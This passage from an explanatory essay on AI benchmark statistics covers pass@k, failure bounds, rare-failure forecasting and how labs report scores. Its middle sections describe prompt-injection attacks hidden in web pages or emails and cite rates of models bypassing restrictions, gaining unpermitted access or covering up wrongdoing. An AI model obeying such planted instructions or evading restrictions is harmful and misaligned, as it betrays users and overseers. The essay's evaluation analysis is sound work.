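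Detection could stop many attempts that would succeed on an undefended network. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. Only 19% of otherwise successful attempts would get through, and a success rate of 70% would fall to about 14%. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how little we can learn about a defended network from a score on an undefended one. AISI makes no claim about well-defended systems and says it is building tests with active monitoring.

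A large number of successes can also reflect a large number of attempts. After Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in their software in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the increase may come from more searching. Separating the effect of more searching from that of a better model would require knowing how many attempts the organisations made and how many flaws older models would have found with the same budget. Epoch was much more confident that the model had improved at building exploits, where benchmark scores put it about seven months ahead of the trend.

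Defenders of best-case scores reply that some failures have no consequences. A person who can run software privately can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing, so d is zero for that part of the work. They may also need only one success, because a working result can be reused without running the model again. For work like this, pass@k with a large k is a realistic score, and pass@1 would understate the threat.

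Best-case scores also give earlier warning. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from about 27% to 59% between two OpenAI models released less than two months apart. A task that a model completes once in 50 attempts may be routine for its successor, so a policy based on pass@1 would leave less time to prepare.

Both sides are right about different parts of an attack. A fair estimate would use a large k for work that an attacker can do and check in private, and something close to pass@1 for work that a defender can see. Readers can't make this estimate from a report that gives only one overall score.

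### What a run of failures rules out

A model that fails ten times out of ten may still succeed quite often. To find the highest success rate consistent with the result, set the chance of ten failures to 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

This gives p = 26%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all ten attempts less than 5% of the time, so 26% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For a larger number of attempts n, the limit is close to 3/n, or about 3% after 100 failures.

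The limit has to be compared with the number of attempts that a real person could make. If an evaluator sees n failures and no successes, the upper limit on pass@K for someone with K attempts is

1 − 0.05^(K/n)

If K equals n, the limit is 95%, so an evaluator who makes as many attempts as an attacker could and sees no success has ruled out very little. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance is below 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means about 2,800 failures in a row.

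The same calculation applies to the number of challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's test on real software and hardware. If those seven are typical of their difficulty level, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of challenges at that level. Running the same seven more times wouldn't lower this limit.

These limits account only for bad luck in sampling. They apply only if an attacker uses the same model, tools, instructions and budget, and changing any of these could raise the success rate. For this reason, OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on capability. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks and found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that maximum.

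A finding that a model can't do something needs to name the exact version tested, because it can soon go out of date. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. On the company network, completions rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. If the earlier version had also had a 30% success rate on Cooling Tower, it would have failed ten attempts in a row less than 3% of the time, so the model had probably improved.

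Recording how far each attempt got makes a run of failures more informative. No model had completed AISI's better-protected network, called Doing Life, by July 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of its 10 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 got as far as step 22. Both would have a pass@10 of zero, as would a model that never got past the first step. A model that regularly stops two steps from the end is much less reassuring, though the last steps could be the hardest.

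A claim that a model can't do harm needs a best-case score, measured with the best available tools and a generous budget, and an upper limit on the success rate. A low pass@1 isn't enough, because an attacker may be able to try many times.

### Rare failures in everyday use

For a deployed model, pass@k should count failures rather than successes, which makes it the chance of at least one failure in k runs. A model that fails in one run out of 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs. At a million runs a day, its developer would see about 100 failures daily.

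Whether to report the chance of at least one failure or the expected number of failures depends on the harm. For insulting replies, the expected number is more useful, since 200 are about twice as bad as 100. If a single failure could destroy a company's data, the chance of at least one is more useful.

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from its own staff's work. A type of misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur about once in 18,000. Similarly, Astra never attacked a planted decoy in one test, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit in real use.

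Published failure rates also use different units. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to bypass restrictions or gain access it shouldn't have in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The Mythos Preview report gives a rate below one in a million for clear attempts by earlier versions of the model to cover up wrongdoing, but that rate is per coding transcript. A completion is a single response, and a long coding session can contain hundreds. If each completion has an independent 0.01% chance of a failure, a session of 100 has about a 1% chance of at least one. These rates also include only the failures that monitoring detected. If it misses half of them, the true rate is twice the reported one.

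A lower failure rate doesn't always mean lower risk. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. If a new model fails half as often but people give it three times as much work, the number of failures rises by half. Each failure may also do more damage if the work is more sensitive.

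### Attackers who can keep trying

Attackers cause some failures deliberately. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. The developer wants the model to resist every time, so the natural score for the defence is pass^k. The attacker's score is pass@k, and the two add up to 100%.

Anthropic reports results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a set of 1,130 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks and reports 15-attempt rates of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the attack sets differ, Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

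In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure is the better measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, because the first covers only the risk from one random attempt.

Anthropic calls the test deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But one hidden instruction on a public web page gives the attacker an attempt at every agent that reads it. The expected number of successes is the single-attempt rate multiplied by the number of agents. At 0.56%, an instruction that 10,000 agents read would succeed about 56 times.

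At-least-once scores can be noisy when successes are rare. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. A few lucky attempts can account for that rise, so it is poor evidence that the safeguard made anything worse.

### Forecasting failures before release

Developers can't run a model as many times before release as users will afterwards, so they have to forecast how it will behave. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model write a new last reply, and uses an automatic grader to look for policy violations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, before any filtering by other safeguards.

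To check the method, OpenAI replayed conversations with the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting completed work. Errors tended to be larger for the rarest kinds of banned content, but in most cases by no more than chance would explain. Replaying conversations works well for failures that happen a few times in 100,000 replies. At a rate of 8.6 per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 replies would contain no violation 42% of the time. Detecting much rarer failures would take millions of replies.

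The spread of failures across prompts matters as much as the average. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 runs on average. It might have the same chance of failing on every prompt, or always fail on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. An evaluator who runs 1,000 prompts ten times each has a 63% chance of seeing a failure in the first case but only a 10% chance in the second. With 10,000 prompts run once each, the chance is 63% in both cases. New prompts are therefore at least as useful as repeated runs for finding rare failures.

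*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests a way to extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For misuse, one of the quantities it tries to forecast is the worst-query risk, the highest chance of a harmful response among all the prompts users will send. The evaluator measures the chance of a harmful response for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecasts the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. One method fits a curve only to the highest values in the sample, using a result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. A simpler method assumes the values follow a log-normal distribution.

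The extreme-value method had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for the log-normal method. If the logarithms are natural, the forecasts were typically wrong by factors of about 5 and 11. For forecasts to 10,000 prompts, raising the sample from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the extreme-value method's error from 2.15 to 1.29, but the log-normal method's error only from 2.10 to 2.03. The log-normal curve probably has the wrong shape at the extreme, which a larger sample can't fix.

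A fivefold error is large, but the forecast can still be useful. If the estimated chance of a harmful response to the worst prompt is one in a million, the true chance would still be at most one in 200,000. If the estimate is one in ten, the true chance could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, and the developer should test further before release. Neither method can anticipate a kind of prompt missing from the sample, such as a new form of attack that users invent after release.

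## Which score a claim about a product needs

A claim about a product should report the accuracy of what the buyer receives at the price the buyer pays. A buyer who gets one answer per question needs to know pass@1. If the product makes several attempts and chooses one before replying, the buyer needs to know the accuracy of the chosen answer. Pass@k describes a product only if the buyer gets all k attempts and can tell which one is right, and the claim should then count the work of checking them as well as the price.

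### Products that return one answer

A model can get lucky on a single run of a benchmark, so pass@1 should be an average over several runs. If a model solves each of 100 problems half the time, its score on one run has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic averaged most scores over five trials. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, Fable 5.1 attempted each task 15 times and succeeded in 55.8% of attempts. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for this test, almost exactly what one would get by treating every trial as a separate task. A buyer who wants to predict performance on similar tasks should therefore allow for a larger error.

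The results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, suggest how much larger the standard error can be. The number of trials was similar, but the standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points. Each model's success rate was at least 80% or at most 20% on two thirds of the tasks, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks.

The score should also come from the setting the buyer will pay for. Many models let users choose an effort level, and higher levels use more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort and $2.72 one level below. The lower setting scored 65 on the firm's index of overall ability, and OpenAI lists Fable 5.1's best score as 65.7, so the extra $1.04 per task raised the score by roughly a point at most.

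### Products that choose before they answer

Some products make several attempts internally and return one answer. An evaluator should treat such a product as a single system and each reply as one attempt. If the product draws 16 answers and returns the most common, the evaluator should run the whole process several times and average the results. Counting a success whenever any of the 16 answers was right would give pass@16, but the buyer sees only one of those answers. It would be the same mistake to run the product five times and count a success if any reply was right.

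The price has to include the attempts that the product throws away, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues' cost per task did for their patch-selecting system.

Running several attempts can also delay the answer, even when they run in parallel. If one attempt in ten takes over an hour, a product that waits for all eight of its attempts will take over an hour 57% of the time.

Scores for teams of agents need the same treatment, although the agents cooperate rather than make independent attempts. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5% in the same two setups. A chart that compared the team score for Opus 4.8 with the single-agent score for Mythos 5, without labeling them, would show the weaker model slightly ahead.

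Readers can also easily credit a team of AI agents with gains that came from something else. Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, as a single agent without tools. It scored 38.6% with tools, and the multi-agent version, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 44.4%. Tools account for 13 of the 19 points between the first score and the last. xAI can fairly quote 44.4% to someone buying Heavy, but someone buying ordinary Grok 4 should expect one of the lower scores.

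Anthropic tested teams of agents on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. A team of five copies of Fable 5.1 reached a score of 0.6 in half the time that one agent needed, and a lead agent that could create its own helpers had the highest final score. The teams used more tokens to reach a given score. Anthropic plotted the scores against delay and tokens, so readers can judge whether the speed is worth the money. But it calculated the delay from fixed processing speeds, so the figures leave out time spent waiting for busy servers. The tests also used an internal version of the service, and Anthropic advises using the results only to compare set-ups.

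### Buyers who check the answers themselves

A person who asks again after a bad answer, or who picks from several suggestions, acts as the verifier. Their time can easily cost more than the computing.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while a more expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time. A buyer who makes up to five attempts with the cheap model, stopping at the first correct answer, succeeds 92% of the time and pays an average of $1.15 for computing. One attempt with the more expensive model costs more and succeeds less often.

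Suppose each answer takes ten minutes to check and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. The buyer checks an average of 2.3 of the cheap model's answers per task, which brings the total cost to $24.21 per task. One answer from the more expensive model costs $15, including the check. Dividing each total by the model's success rate gives $26.25 per correct answer for the cheap model and $18.75 for the more expensive one.

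| Time to check one answer | Cost per correct answer, cheap model | Cost per correct answer, dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| None (automatic test) | $1.25 | $6.25 |
| 1 minute | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| 4 minutes | $11.25 | $11.25 |
| 10 minutes | $26.25 | $18.75 |

In general, let the cheap model cost c per attempt and succeed with probability p, let the dearer model cost C and succeed with probability q, and let each check cost r. A correct answer then costs (c + r)/p or (C + r)/q, and the cheap model is the better buy when

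r < (pC − qc)/(q − p)

Here the limit is $4, or four minutes of the reviewer's time.

This calculation favors the cheap model because it assumes that every task is equally hard. If the model has an 80% success rate on half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is still 40%, but the reviewer reads five wrong answers for each task it can't solve. With four-minute checks, a correct answer then costs about $28 instead of $11.25. The more expensive model's price would also rise if its failures were concentrated in the same way and the buyer kept retrying. The example also assumes that the reviewer never approves a wrong answer, but a tired person reading the fifth version of a document may well do so.

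Long documents are slow to check even when the work is good. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey AI, grades each piece of legal work on a list of typically about 56 criteria. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks. A lawyer would therefore have to check every document for faults and would find some in about four out of five. The best of three versions might be better than a single attempt, but the lawyer would have to read all three to find it.

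### The three scores of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, gives three scores for one model on the 2024 AIME.

| How OpenAI chose the answer | Score | What a buyer would need |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample | 74% | One call |
| The most common of 64 answers | 83% | 64 calls, and a program to count the answers |
| The top answer of 1,000, as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% | 1,000 calls, and the same scoring function |

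None of these scores is pass@k, so OpenAI could have sold any of the methods behind them as a service. But the 93% depended on a scoring function that wasn't part of the release.

The announcement opens by claiming that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on this exam. That claim is based on the 93% score, or 13.9 out of 15. For that score, o1 answered every question 1,000 times, while each student sat the exam once. With one sample per question, o1 averaged 11.1.

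OpenAI released only an early version of o1 that day, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% with one sample and 56.7% by consensus. Someone who read about the 93% and then opened ChatGPT would have been using a model that got less than half as many AIME questions right per attempt. All of these figures are in the announcement, but the 44.6% is in an appendix.

The appendix also shows that voting doesn't add a fixed amount that readers could subtract. On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0% and o1-preview's from 73.3% to 78.3%, which put o1-preview marginally ahead. On the biology questions, voting lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

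### The Grok 3 chart

A few months later, a similar chart led to a public argument. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the reasoning version of Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME at the company's "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* also gives a score of 77.3%, apparently for a single attempt, which would mean that majority voting raised the score by 16 points.

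LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reports that an OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart left out the consensus score for OpenAI's competing model, o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the accusations "completely wrong", said xAI had used the same method as OpenAI, and posted a chart of results on the 2024 exam.

Babuschkin was right that the method came from OpenAI. In the o1 announcement, solid bars showed single-attempt scores and shading showed consensus scores. LatestLY mentions that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those charts compared its own models.

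But using the same method doesn't justify leaving out a competitor's score. Voting added 9 points to o1's score on one year's exam and apparently 16 to Grok 3's on the next, enough to change the order of two close models. OpenAI's appendix gave both AIME scores for all three models it compared, so readers could compare scores of the same kind. They can't do that with a chart that shows consensus scores for one company and single-attempt scores for another, even if every bar is accurate.

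In its launch text, xAI labelled the 93.3% as a consensus score but did not label Grok 3's 84.6% on GPQA or its 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. It then told customers to press the "Think" button to use the model's reasoning, without saying how many attempts the button would run. If the button ran one, customers should have expected about 77% on that year's AIME.

### The small print in late 2026

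Recent launches disclose more, although the important details are often in notes. According to a note on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, each score in the tables is the highest from any effort level. This is a mild form of reporting the best run. If five levels were equally good and each score had an independent error of one point, the highest would be 1.2 points too high on average. Buyers also can't tell which effort level produced a score, so they can't work out what it would cost. OpenAI also notes that it ran the tests in its research environment or through its developer interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different results because its instructions and tools differ.

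Anthropic reports scores at maximum effort by default, but it made an exception for Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, a test of whether code changes are fit to merge into a project. The model scored highest at medium effort, so Anthropic reports that score. At higher effort, the model made more small changes that nobody had asked for, which count as failures on this test. Anthropic named the setting and plotted score against cost at every effort level, so buyers can look up the level they intend to use.

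A score listed under one product's name may come from a different product. For two tests, the Fable scores in OpenAI's tables come from Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. One of the two tests is ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Fable may well refuse to do this for ordinary customers, so they shouldn't expect the 30.4% shown in the Fable 5.1 column.

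Refusals can greatly change a product's score. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request, customers can have another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18% with this fallback on and 55.56% when refused questions counted as failures. The first figure is right for a customer who uses the fallback, even though some of the answers come from the older model, and the second is right for one who doesn't. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the fallback made a difference of only 0.22 points, so a buyer whose questions fall outside the affected subjects would hardly notice.

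Comparisons between companies can also mix settings. Anthropic's results for Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, compare Claude models at maximum effort with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium effort. The Gemini score came from the test's creator, Surge AI, and Anthropic labels its effort level. A reader can't tell how much of the gap would remain if Gemini also ran at maximum effort.

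A time limit or a cap on steps can make an old model look worse than customers would find it. On a set of recent Chrome flaws, OpenAI lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sevenfold difference. But according to a footnote, the test cut Sol off after 300 turns, a limit real customers wouldn't have, and Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that.

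None of these notes describes voting or selection among parallel answers. But OpenAI also offers a more expensive mode, GPT-6 Astra Pro, to customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and the launch tables have no column for it. In its 2025 safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro as GPT-5 using parallel computation while it answers. If Astra Pro works the same way, its buyers need a separate score for the whole system, with its own price and response time.

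Buyers can't work out what a task will cost from token prices alone. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, less than it charged for Fable 5.1. A fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at double both prices. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* measured an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task at maximum effort, and ranked the model first of 74 for intelligence and last of 73 for cost.

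### Agents that repeat a task unattended

When an agent files invoices every night, no one is there to pick out its good runs, so the buyer needs every run to succeed. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, therefore suits a claim about this agent better than pass@1. With a 90% success rate per run, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 43%. Raising that chance to 90% takes a success rate of 98.7% per run. Over a year of nightly runs, even a 99.9% success rate gives only a 69% chance of no failures.

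The right k is the number of runs between checks by a person. If a product runs once each working day and someone reviews the log every Friday, a failure on Monday can do damage for four days. The score to use is then pass^5, the probability that all five runs succeed.

Anthropic gives all three scores for Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and business tasks that agents carry out with 32 applications. Each model attempted every task three times.

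| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |

Opus 4.8 solved seven more tasks than Fable 5.1 at least once, but Fable 5.1 solved two more every time. Someone who checks each result and can retry would do better with Opus 4.8 on this evidence, while someone who leaves the agent alone has no reason to prefer it. (Two tasks is too small a lead to show that Fable 5.1 is more dependable, and its scores include the effect of safeguards that Anthropic switched off for the other models.)

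Fable 5.1 solved 79 tasks every time, 20 never, and only nine inconsistently, so a buyer with one recurring task can learn a lot by trying the model on it. Three successful runs are still weak evidence for a task that will run every night, since an agent with an 80% success rate will succeed three times in a row about half the time.

Many agents aren't yet close to being reliable enough for a claim that they can work unsupervised. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether an agent can complete a business process from start to finish while following company policy. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in OpenAI's September comparison, at 41.4%. At that average, a customer would have to find out which processes the agent handles reliably before letting it run them unsupervised.

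### When a best-case score belongs in a launch

Developers have two good reasons to publish best-case scores. The first is that the scores show what a model could reach with more computing or better selection. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The rules allow 50 submissions per problem. When the system chose its 50 using the public tests, a learned scoring function and tests it had written itself, it earned 213 points. Choosing at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it earned 362, above the gold medal threshold.

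The 213 is the score under the contest's rules. The 362 would be misleading as a claim about how the model ranks against students, but it showed that the model could already write much better solutions than its selection method could find. That helps developers decide whether to work on selection or on the model itself. The 362 would also interest a customer with a complete set of tests and the budget for 10,000 attempts.

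Pass@1 would understate how useful a product is to someone who can check its outputs easily and reliably. For instance, a company that uses a model to search for faster versions of a program can time each version automatically and keep the fastest, provided its tests catch versions that give wrong results.

Both reasons depend on disclosure. A best-case score should come with k, the selection method and the pass@1 from the same settings. Buyers also need to know whether they can get that selection method, how much the whole process costs and how long it takes. If a company compares its model with a competitor's, both scores should use the same k. A caption would have room for these details about the middle score in the o1 announcement: 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts, compared with 74% for one attempt, using 64 times as much computation, from a model not yet on sale.
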